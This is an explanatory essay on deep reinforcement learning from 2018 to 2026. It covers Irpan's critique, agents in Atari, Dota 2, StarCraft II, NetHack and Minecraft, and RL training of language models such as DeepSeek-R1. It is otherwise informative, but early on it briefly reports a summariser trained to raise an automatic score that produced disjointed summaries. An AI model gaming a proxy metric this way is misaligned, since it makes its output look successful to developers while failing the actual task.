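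Irpan's essay has the opposite bias. He said that he usually cited papers for their negative examples and left out the positive ones, and that he knew the work of a few large laboratories best. His examples show that the problems were real, but not how common they were.

He also looked at what the successes had in common, and found several conditions that made learning easier:

- The agent can gather almost unlimited experience, as it can in Atari and Go.
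- Researchers have simplified the problem. An early *Dota 2* program, for example, played only one-on-one games with a single character.
- The agent can learn by self-play.
- The reward measures exactly what people want, such as winning a game.
- If the reward is only a stand-in, it at least arrives often.

Irpan stressed that none of these conditions was strictly necessary. DQN, for instance, learned Atari games without self-play. Another system used RL to design neural networks in only 12,800 attempts, partly because it was rewarded for the accuracy of each finished network, which was what its designers cared about. By contrast, when Salesforce trained a text summariser to raise a standard automatic score, the score went up but the summaries became disjointed, and the company used a different model.

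These conditions help explain why success at Go did not lead quickly to a household robot. A robot cannot learn housework through self-play, and there is no easy way to gather realistic experience or simple score to measure success. In early 2018 Irpan could find only two clear commercial uses of deep RL, both at Google: data-centre cooling and a service that designed image-recognition networks. He thought other companies might be keeping successful uses secret, but that deep RL was more likely still too unreliable for most of them.

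### The replies

Two years after the essay, Tessler, a researcher at the Technion in Israel, wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that most of the problems the essay raised had been tackled. He pointed to algorithms that needed less experience, learned from existing data or worked out a reward from people's preferences. By "works" he meant that an algorithm should find good solutions consistently instead of failing on many random seeds, and he thought recent algorithms met that standard.

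Tessler worked mainly on simulated robots, and his results show how widely the claim applied. Other researchers had reported that the TD3 algorithm failed completely on the humanoid task, but after a little tuning he matched the best published results with it. This suggests that the earlier conclusion was wrong, but also that results still depended heavily on settings. On Hopper, TD3 did best with a discount factor of about 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps, and training became unstable when he raised the discount factor further. Swimmer needed a longer horizon. Tessler wrote that it was unclear how well the usual discounting would work in less repetitive real-world tasks.

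Mannor, Tessler's colleague on the same Technion blog, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?* He described the pessimists as believing that RL works only with huge amounts of data and on problems where overfitting does no harm, and wrote that there was "no indication that the pessimists are wrong". The two applied different standards, as Tessler asked whether algorithms reliably solved simulated tasks and Mannor asked whether an engineer could trust them in a product such as a car. Mannor wanted a system that could explain its decisions, adapt to new conditions and recognise when it was performing badly, and he thought research on games had done little towards any of this.

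Later results were a more convincing answer to the complaint about sample efficiency, at least for Atari. Part of the inefficiency came from settings researchers had chosen for very long runs. According to *CURL* (2020), van Hasselt and colleagues made Rainbow more data-efficient in 2019 by tuning its settings for runs of 100,000 steps, less than two hours of play.

In 2021 researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of California, Berkeley went much further with EfficientZero, an agent that learned to predict how a game would respond to its actions and used these predictions to plan. Its median score passed human level after the same 100,000 steps, or about 400,000 frames. That is roughly 1/45 of the frames Rainbow had needed, although the two medians are not strictly comparable because EfficientZero's covered only 26 games. Those games did not include Montezuma's Revenge, on which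 DQN had failed. Irpan's figures were accurate for 2018 but did not show a permanent limit. EfficientZero still required training a separate agent for each game, so it did not solve the problem of transfer.

### Irpan's list of plausible futures

Irpan ended his essay with nine ways deep RL might improve. He gave no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score them as forecasts, but readers can compare them with later events.

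| Plausible future | What happened |
|---|---|
| RL serves only as the fine-tuning step | Became the main approach for language models |
| Agents learn the reward function | Widely used for language models, with rewards learned from people's preferences |
| Good prior knowledge shortens learning | Yes, mostly through pretraining on text |
| Transfer from earlier tasks | Strong for pretrained models, weak for agents trained from scratch on games |
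| Learning a model of the world saves experience | Yes on Atari, as EfficientZero showed |
| Extra learning signals supplement sparse rewards | Helped in Atari agents, including EfficientZero |
| Harder, more varied environments make learning easier | Some support from CoinRun and OpenAI's robot hand |
| Better hardware solves everything | Helped greatly, but together with new methods |
| Imperfect solutions are good enough | Too vague to check |

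In a harder version of the game CoinRun, agents trained on more levels eventually did better even on those training levels. This was surprising because a larger training set is usually harder to fit in machine learning. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that the easier levels taught skills the agents needed for the harder ones.

The idea of using RL "just as the fine-tuning step" turned out to be the most important. Irpan took it from the original AlphaGo and reasoned that another method could quickly supply a sensible starting policy, which would make exploration much easier, and RL could then refine it. From 2022, language model developers applied the same approach on a far larger scale.

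Later in 2018 Andrey Kurenkov, a graduate student at Stanford, argued in The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw* that the basic mistake was making agents learn from scratch. He compared this to learning a board game by losing thousands of times because nobody will explain the rules. He noted that AlphaGo Zero had needed millions of games to reach a level that most people reach almost immediately. He wanted agents to start with prior experience or instructions, as people do.

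Neither of them foresaw that much of that knowledge would later come from internet text, which was not written to train agents. Irpan expected that good prior knowledge would be very hard to design by hand. He was most excited about metalearning, in which an agent practises many related tasks so that it can learn the next one faster. For example, a robot might learn to navigate warehouses in general and then adapt to a particular one. He also thought deep RL still lacked an equivalent of ImageNet, and had heard that Universe had been too difficult to serve as one.

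## 2018 to 2023: the record on long games

While Irpan and Kurenkov were describing what deep RL could not do, several laboratories were already training agents on games far longer than Go. Between 2018 and 2023, agents outscored the average person at Montezuma's Revenge, beat the world champions at Dota 2 and found diamonds in Minecraft. They did badly at NetHack, where hand-written programs stayed ahead. These games require players to act well for thousands of steps, so they are some of the best tests of long-horizon learning from this period. But every agent had some help, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing what the help was.

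### Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores a pyramid of 24 rooms. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the route to the first points: down a ladder, onto a pole, across to a platform, down another ladder, over an enemy and up a third ladder to a key. DQN, which explored only by taking occasional random actions, never reached the key, so it scored zero.

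The first remedy that worked was to reward agents for novelty. In 2016 a DeepMind team led by Marc Bellemare added a bonus to the game's own points:

$$\text{bonus}(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

N(s) is the number of times the agent has met situation s, and β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first. The exact same screen rarely appears twice, so the team used a statistical model to estimate N from how familiar a screen was. After 50 million frames, an agent with the bonus had reached 15 rooms, compared with two for an agent without it.

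OpenAI's random network distillation, published in 2018, measured novelty by training one network to predict the outputs of another, whose weights were random and fixed. The predictions were less accurate for new screens than for familiar ones, so the error could serve as the bonus. An agent using this method averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for the average person.

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) call one weakness of novelty bonuses detachment. An agent may explore half of one corridor and then wander into another. When it comes back, it has already used up the bonus at the start of the first corridor, so nothing draws it towards the unexplored half. A second weakness, derailment, arises because most agents keep trying random actions on the way to a promising place and often fail to get there.

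Ecoffet and colleagues, who worked at Uber, designed Go-Explore to avoid both problems:

1. Keep an archive of the places reached so far, treating similar-looking screens as one place, and store the best route to each.
2. Choose a promising place from the archive and return to it without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there with random actions, and add any new places to the archive.
4. Train a policy to reproduce the best routes even when the game randomly disturbs its actions.

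A hypothetical game with 20 two-way choices, where any wrong choice ends the game, shows why returning first helps so much. An agent that chooses at random wins about one game in a million. An agent that can return to its furthest point and remembers what failed there makes at most one mistake per choice, so it wins within 21 games.

| Player | Year | Average score | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 0 | none |
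| Average person | | 4,753 | |
| Random network distillation | 2018 | 8,152 | novelty bonus |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 9,352 | two novelty bonuses |
| Go-Explore | 2020 | 43,791 | can restore a saved game |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge | 2020 | 1,731,645 | also receives position, room, level and keys |

Knowledge of the game raised Go-Explore's score about fortyfold, past the human record of 1.2 million. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes an earlier version that averaged 43,763 without that knowledge and 666,474 with it.

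In these experiments, the agent returned to a place by restoring a saved state of the simulator, which a physical robot cannot do. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that learned to travel back by itself. In a simulated robotics task, the version that restored states learned to put an object on any of four shelves with 99% reliability, while PPO found no reward in a billion frames.

DeepMind's Agent57, announced in March 2020, explored without restoring saved games. It combined two bonuses for reaching new places, one that faded over the whole of training and one that reset each time a game began. It also learned a family of policies, some that explored heavily and some that mostly sought points, each with its own discount factor. A controller chose among them based on how well each was working. Agent57 was the first deep RL agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari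 games, but it needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play, to do so on the slowest one.

Ecoffet and colleagues point out that a concurrent Atari result, apparently Agent57's, came from easier tests with little randomness. Either way, the stall on Montezuma's Revenge was fairly short. Agents went from scoring zero to outscoring the average person in about three years, although they still had to learn each game separately.

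### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's base, with each player controlling one character. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 150 moves in Go. It used five copies of one network, which OpenAI trained from random weights by self-play, using the PPO algorithm. In August 2018 it lost to professional players at The International, the game's main tournament. On 13 April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none.

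OpenAI (2018) trained the system with an unusually high discount factor, which it raised from 0.998 to 0.9997 during one run. OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times a second, so a reward lost half its weight after

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.9997} \approx 2{,}310 \text{ steps}, \qquad \frac{2{,}310}{7.5} \approx 308 \text{ seconds}$$

or about five minutes. By OpenAI's calculation, the longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second, and Rainbow's was 4.4 seconds. Even so, the result of a 45-minute game has only about 0.2% of its weight at the first move. OpenAI Five looked much further ahead than earlier agents, but not over a whole game.

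Reinforcement learning's success in long games surprised OpenAI's developers. In June 2018, OpenAI wrote that RL researchers, itself included, had generally believed that long horizons would need fundamentally new methods, such as hierarchical RL. After the victory over OG, OpenAI repeated that it had expected to need such ideas, but that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". The developers had worked on the problem and had little reason to invent their earlier doubts, which proved too pessimistic, although reporting those doubts also made OpenAI's achievement look more impressive.

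Some experimental evidence supports the claim about horizons. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) took an agent trained with an effective horizon of three minutes and continued its training with horizons from 45 seconds to 12 minutes. Longer horizons gave higher win rates, though the gains became smaller. The agent was already skilled, so the experiment does not show that an untrained agent could learn with such a long horizon.

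#### How much help OpenAI Five had

The agent received rewards throughout the game as well as at the end, based on things players track, such as money, kills and deaths. In an experiment with a simpler one-on-one version of Dota 2, OpenAI rewarded an agent based only on whether it won or lost. The agent still reached semi-professional level, but it learned about ten times more slowly than one that also received rewards during play, and it did not become as strong.

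OpenAI also simplified the game. The system could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the rules excluded items that let a player control several units. Hand-written code decided which items and abilities to buy. The agent received about 16,000 numbers describing the game at each step, because drawing and processing the screen would have taken far too much computing power.

OpenAI tried to add more heroes before the match with OG. After several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, the system played the new ones at about the level of the top 5% of players, but it was not improving fast enough to reach professional level in time. OpenAI thought the problem was solvable and suggested that the network might have been too small or the training too short, but it retired OpenAI Five from competition without finding out whether this was right.

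The training took 45,000 years of simulated play over ten months. The main difference between the team that lost in 2018 and the one that won in 2019 was that the winning team was trained with eight times as much computing. Berner and colleagues put the total at about 770 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second). Much of this went into training a system whose design was still changing. A new agent trained with the final design needed about a fifth as much computing and beat the old one in over 98% of games.

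OpenAI let the public play against the system for four days to find out whether people could exploit its weaknesses. The system won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Those wins included 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, often because they were losing, but the win rate without these games is still 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams won at least once, so the system had weaknesses, but it was far more robust than the laser-tag agents that could compete only with their training partners.

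#### AlphaStar

In a 2016 survey, researchers gave dated forecasts for StarCraft II, a war game in which each player manages an economy and an army. In matches shown in January 2019, DeepMind's agent AlphaStar beat each of two professionals five games to none. These games used one map and one of the game's three races, and AlphaStar could observe everything visible on the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. One of the professionals then beat a version that had to use a camera.

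The final version of DeepMind's StarCraft II system, AlphaStar, published in October 2019, played all three races using a camera view and was limited to 22 actions every five seconds. It ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official European server, but these results did not show that it could beat the best players.

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar (final version) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | random weights | imitation of 971,000 human games |
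| Opponents in training | current and past copies of itself | a league of different agents |
| Reward | winning, plus frequent smaller rewards | winning, plus rewards for following human strategies |
| Main restrictions | 17 of 117 heroes, scripted purchases | camera view, limited rate of actions |

Imitation gave AlphaStar much of its strength. Before any RL, the network trained to copy human games was already better than about 84% of players. RL then raised it to the top 0.2%, and DeepMind did not discount the reward for winning. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) noted in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* that neither AlphaStar nor OpenAI Five had an explicit hierarchy of skills, even though both played games that took thousands of actions. This is good evidence that a long horizon was less of a barrier than many people had thought, at least where a simulator could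 supply enormous amounts of experience.

### NetHack

NetHack is an old, text-based game in which the player descends through about 50 dungeon levels, finds an amulet and returns to the surface. Winning, called ascending, can take more than 100,000 steps, and death is permanent. A simulator can run the game quickly, so researchers could collect a lot of experience. But the game generates a new dungeon each time, so an agent could not memorise one route as it could in Montezuma's Revenge.

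A 2021 contest in the game NetHack accepted both learning agents and hand-written programs. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, report that hand-written programs took the first three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry with a neural network. Even that entry used RL only to learn fighting and relied on ordinary code for most of the rest. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, put the gap at more than fourfold, perhaps because they compare AutoAscend with a fully neural agent.

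AutoAscend's developers divided the game into strategies that could interrupt one another. While exploring a level, for example, the program switched to combat if it saw a monster and to emergency healing if the fight went badly. It also had simple rules for hunger, such as eating safe corpses first and praying only as a last resort. Hambro and colleagues explain that the learning agents had trouble finding such strategies because the game has many actions and few rewards. They also describe hierarchical learning and credit assignment over long periods as unsolved problems.

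Neither side came close to winning the game. People who win average nearly 7 million points, more than a thousand times AutoAscend's median. Because teams competed on their median score over many games and had to use a variety of characters, some kept weak characters on the safer upper levels, where those characters often starved. The learning agents had still made progress, and the best median score among them was nearly five times that of the 2020 baseline.

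Piterbarg and colleagues then trained networks to imitate AutoAscend, including its choice of strategy at each moment, and added RL. Their best agent's median score was 25% higher than that of earlier neural agents that had also practised in the game. They concluded that larger networks and more data would not be enough to match the best hand-written programs. In 2024 another team got an imitation-trained agent to about 10,000 points by keeping it from forgetting its skills during RL, but only with one of the easier characters.

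#### Language models and the first wins

More recent work on NetHack has mostly used language models, which have already learned a lot about the game from text. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, found that despite this knowledge, 14 models rarely got past the first dungeon level when they had to choose every keystroke. The researchers then gave them 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. With these, GPT-5 reached the fourth level in 84% of games, compared with 3% without them. When the researchers trained two smaller models with RL, the average gain in dungeon depth was about seven times as large with the skills as without them. Theories of hierarchical RL had predicted this benefit in the 1990s, but people again had to write the skills.

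Memory can make a similar difference. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let coding agents search a record of everything they had seen and done. Each game's score was the percentage of human games that went on to win after reaching the same dungeon and experience levels. The best single game scored 25.7%. In the standard test, where an agent sees only its last 16 observations and has no tools, the best published game scored 20.6% and was played by GPT-6 Astra. The best *PRO-LONG* score within a series of five games was 40.8%, but the series repeated the same dungeon, so an agent could learn what lay ahead.

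The same model has since won the game with more help. Kenny (2026) reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, a post on a personal blog, that Astra ascended on 21 September 2026 after 37,140 game turns. It was the model's third attempt, and Kenny believes it was the first recorded win by a language-model agent. Astra played on a public server, which keeps a record of the game. Before playing, it wrote its own software for reading the screen, storing notes and automating routine actions, and it could consult the game's source code. It also played a Valkyrie, one of the easiest characters. In November, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) announced further wins in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, a post on the blog of their company, Antithesis.

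Astra's one win in three attempts shows that NetHack is not out of reach, but three attempts are too few to estimate how reliable Astra is. The win does not show that an agent could learn the game from scratch by trial and error, and progress by such agents in NetHack remains stalled. Their nearest recent success is in Craftax, a much faster game with elements of NetHack and Minecraft. Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, trained a small network from scratch with PPO and reached 71% of the maximum return after 20 billion steps.

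### Minecraft

Minecraft has no set goal, so researchers chose the task of getting a diamond, which requires a long chain of steps. A player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a better one, find and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe and then dig for the diamond.

The 2019 MineRL contest asked teams to train an agent to obtain a diamond in Minecraft. The organisers supplied about 60 million frames of human play but limited each entry to 8 million steps of practice (about 111 hours of play) and four days on one graphics processor. Teams made more than 600 submissions, but no agent obtained a diamond. The contest was meant to test sample efficiency, so its results are weak evidence of what the same methods could have done with more practice.

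OpenAI's Video PreTraining, published in June 2022, relied on a much larger amount of human play. Online videos show what happens on the screen but not which keys the player pressed, so OpenAI paid people to record about 2,000 hours of play along with their key presses and mouse movements, and trained a network to infer the actions from the pictures. This network labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and OpenAI trained a second network to imitate the labelled play. OpenAI then improved the second network using RL with rewards for each item in the chain.

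The resulting agent found diamonds, and in 2.5% of its ten-minute games it made a diamond pickaxe. Skilled people usually need over 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to make one. An agent that started RL with random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to collect wood reliably. As with the web tasks, imitation gave the agent the prior knowledge it needed to explore effectively.

Six months later, DeepMind's DreamerV3 found diamonds without training on any human play. It learned a model of how the game responds to actions and trained its policy mostly on short sequences generated by this model. In the January 2023 preprint, 24 of 40 runs obtained at least one diamond within 100 million steps. The first diamond came after 29 million steps, more than three times the contest's limit. The same settings worked on many other kinds of tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots, which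 addressed one of the complaints about deep RL's sensitivity to settings.

DreamerV3 also had help. It received a reward for each of 12 steps on the way to the diamond, could craft an item with a single command, and broke blocks much faster than a normal player. Its discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of 333 steps, or about 17 seconds of play, while the whole task takes many minutes. This short horizon was enough because the rewards divided the task into shorter ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence about exploration than about assigning credit over long periods.

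Language models have recently gone further in Minecraft as well. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*, four agents wrote 2,783 short programs to kill the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, in about 27 hours, and died 605 times. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* adds that they played on Easy difficulty, received text instead of pictures, and used an existing software library that could plan routes. The two outlets report different costs, from about $520 to $1,620, but even the highest is far below the cost of OpenAI Five. Because the agents could continue after dying, the game also tested persistence and recovery, whereas one death ends a game of NetHack.

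### Is a long horizon itself the problem?

OpenAI's surprise has a counterpart in theory. In 2018 Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of games an agent must play to learn a task grows at least in proportion to the length of the game. Two years later, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved them wrong for a simple class of tasks. Leaving out smaller factors, they showed that an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy within a number of games that is at most proportional to

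$$\frac{|S|^5\,|A|^4\,(\log H)^3}{\varepsilon^3}$$

Here |S| is the number of possible situations, |A| the number of actions, H the length of the game in steps, and ε how far the policy may fall short of the best one. Making the game 100 times longer, from 100 steps to 10,000, doubles log H and so raises the bound only about eightfold.

The proof works by reusing experience. If an agent has recorded the results of its actions in different situations, it can combine these records to simulate a policy it has never tried. It needs new games only when a policy would often lead to situations for which it has too few records. Longer games also supply more records, so the number of games needed hardly grows with their length, even though the total number of steps does.

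The result depends on several assumptions:

- The numbers of situations and actions are finite, and the agent can tell exactly which situation it is in.
- The rules stay the same from step to step.
- Rewards are never negative, and the total reward in one game is at most 1, however long the game lasts.

The limit on total reward makes the comparison between short and long games fair. If every step could earn up to 1, a longer game would have a larger possible total, and that alone would make it harder to come within a fixed distance of the best score. The limit still allows sparse rewards, such as a single point for winning.

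The theorem isn't useful for real games because they have too many situations. The bound grows 32-fold when the number of situations doubles, and longer games usually have far more of them. A task with 1,000 different choices to learn needs at least 1,000 situations, so it still takes more experience than a task with ten. In Dota 2 or NetHack, a player almost never meets exactly the same situation twice. The algorithm would also have to consider far too many policies for anyone to run it on such a game.

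Still, the theorem helps separate a game's length from other sources of difficulty. A long game can be easy to learn if the same few situations keep recurring. New choices at every step, or a lack of information the agent needs, can make even a short game hard. OpenAI Five only partly supports this distinction. It coped with thousands of steps, and going from 5 to 18 heroes hardly slowed its training, but the heroes OpenAI added later did not reach professional level in time.

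### Why attention moved to language models

Many researchers had doubted all along that RL could be the main route to intelligence. In a keynote talk in December 2016, Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI research, compared intelligence to a cake. Most of the cake was unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labels. Learning from labeled examples was the icing, and RL was the cherry on top. He argued that RL receives far less information to learn from, since a reward provides only a few bits once in a while, whereas predicting the missing parts of a video could provide millions of bits for each example.

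Four prominent RL researchers, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, took nearly the opposite view in the 2021 paper "Reward is enough". They proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that seeks food, for instance, needs to perceive nuts, remember where it buried them and outwit other squirrels. The researchers therefore thought a powerful enough RL agent might develop general intelligence, but they gave no date and guaranteed nothing about how much experience it would need.

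The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because an agent could in principle learn everything from reward and still take far too long for anyone to train. LeCun's objection is about that training time, and the long games mostly support him. The successes needed enormous amounts of play, human demonstrations, or rewards that people had added for intermediate steps. But they also show that RL could matter a great deal, as when it raised AlphaStar from a good amateur to a grandmaster.

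The amount of experience these methods needed was a particular problem outside games, where there is rarely a simulator to practise in. OpenAI itself wrote that this requirement could make its methods impractical outside games and simulations.

The agents were also narrow. In 2018, OpenAI hoped that systems able to master complex video games would be highly general, and it planned to judge the Dota project by its use in real-world tasks. The training software and PPO had other uses, including the robot hand, but the trained Dota player did not. DeepMind had more success with transfer in 2021, when it trained agents on about 700,000 small games in a simulated world called XLand. These agents could handle many new games without further training, but only within that world.

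Language models also required large investments, but they had much broader abilities. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing a few examples in its prompt, while OpenAI Five could play only one game, with 17 heroes. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, nearly five times as much compute as OpenAI Five, so lower training compute does not explain the attention language models received.

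## 2022 to 2026: reinforcement learning applied to language models

From 2022, developers used RL to refine language models pretrained on enormous amounts of text, much as Irpan had suggested in 2018. By 2025, models trained this way could solve hard competition mathematics problems. Pretraining had removed much of the exploration problem, but credit assignment and reliability remained difficult. Many important tasks also had no reward that a computer could reliably check.

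### What a pretrained model changes

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. In RL terms, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives when the answer is complete. Measured in actions, the tasks are very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 23,000 tokens per problem on a 2025 mathematics competition, slightly more than the number of decisions OpenAI Five made in a game of Dota 2.

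A network with random weights could never learn such a task from a reward at the end. If it had a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would write one particular ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ tries. A pretrained model gives most of its probability to sensible continuations, so some of its attempts at a hard problem are likely to be right. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, the chance that 64 attempts include at least one success is

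$$1-(1-0.02)^{64} \approx 0.73$$

If the chance of success were one in a million, only about one batch of 64 attempts in 16,000 would include a success, and training would have almost nothing to reinforce. Pretraining therefore only needs to make success common enough for RL to reinforce, even if the model is still bad at the task. Progress then speeds up, because a model whose success rate has risen from 2% to 10% gets about six successes in 64 attempts instead of one.

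### From human preferences to automatic checks

The first widely used form of RL for language models learned from human preferences. OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in 2022, set the pattern. People compared different answers to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learned to predict which answer they would prefer, and PPO trained the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. The usual formula turns the scores r of two answers into a predicted preference:

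$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores two points more than B, the model predicts that 88% of people would prefer A. This method suits qualities such as helpfulness and tone, which nobody can define exactly. The answers were also fairly short, typically about 500 tokens according to Zhang. But the reward model only approximates what people like, and people disagree with each other.

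A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the known answer. For code, it runs what the model wrote against unit tests. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, this avoids the subjectivity of human preferences. Developers can also score millions of attempts without paying anyone to read them.

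### How DeepSeek-R1 learned

The best-documented example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked solutions. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed a simple format, but not on how the model reasoned.

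The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r is the reward for one answer, G is the number of answers, and A is the advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. Suppose a model gives eight answers and two succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58.

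| Successes in 8 attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The update strongly reinforces a rare success, but the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. PPO normally needs a second network to estimate future reward, which GRPO replaces with the group's average reward. This avoids the unstable value estimates that had caused problems in earlier RL, but gives every token in an answer the same advantage. GRPO limits how much each update can change the probability of a token and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

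DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 generated answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in all. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor's score.

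The model also began to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. Accuracy jumped late in training, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens.

All this took little computing compared with pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the RL used 100,000 hours on graphics processors (GPU-hours), or 3.75% of the computing used for pretraining. The pretrained model could already solve about one AIME problem in six. For a problem with that success rate, 93% of groups of 16 answers would include at least one correct answer.

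R1-Zero was much weaker outside mathematics and code. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added examples of readable reasoning, ordinary training on other kinds of writing, and a second round of RL that included preference rewards. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model answers everyday requests, the score rose from 24.7 to 87.6, while accuracy on AIME barely changed.

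### Does RL add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

R1-Zero's success encouraged the belief that language models could keep discovering new ways to reason, as AlphaGo Zero had discovered new ways to play Go. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

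They compared pretrained models with versions that other groups had trained using RL, on mathematics, code and questions about images. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter pretrained model was ahead by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts.

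An invented example with two problems shows how training can improve one score and reduce the other.

| Model | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Lucky guesses could have inflated the pretrained models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems to check whether the reasoning was sound. In one set, the pretrained model had solved 25 problems that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. They concluded that RL made models more reliable at finding solutions they could already produce but did not extend what they could do. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger one did extend what it could do.

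#### The replies

Longer training is one possible answer. Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, ProRL, which trained a small model for 16,000 GPU-hours on varied reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies the original model lacked.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) challenges the use of total pass@256 as evidence. It tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Total pass@256 still fell because overtraining caused the model to stop solving other problems.

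That evidence is not conclusive, because a model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 28% of the time. A second batch of 256 attempts would therefore solve some "unsolvable" problems without any training. A further experiment avoids this objection. After training only on the hardest group of problems, those with no success in eight attempts, the model had a higher pass@256 on difficult tests than the original model.

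*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems the original model rarely solves. If a correct approach appears in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts will miss it 85% of the time, and training can settle on a wrong approach before sampling the right one. The proposed remedy protects these rare solutions but does not create new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that a well-chosen sequence of problems can take a model past its original limits.

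Part of the disagreement depends on what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can improve simple skills until a model can combine them into solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and the original model gets each one right half the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so pass@256 would almost certainly be zero. If training on shorter problems raised its accuracy to 95% per step, it would solve the long problem 36% of the time, even though RL had only improved its accuracy on steps it could already do.

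This matters for long tasks, because someone who gives an agent a day's work usually wants the first attempt to succeed. A rare correct solution among 256 attempts helps only if it can be easily recognised, and it doesn't help if a failed attempt does damage.

Theory and experiments still suggest that RL depends on what the original model can already do. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Foster and colleagues that, in many cases, RL succeeds only if the original model already gives good answers enough probability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the internals of models and found that RL changed which answers they produced without reshaping how they represented errors in arithmetic reasoning. This is evidence for sharpening, but only in arithmetic reasoning.

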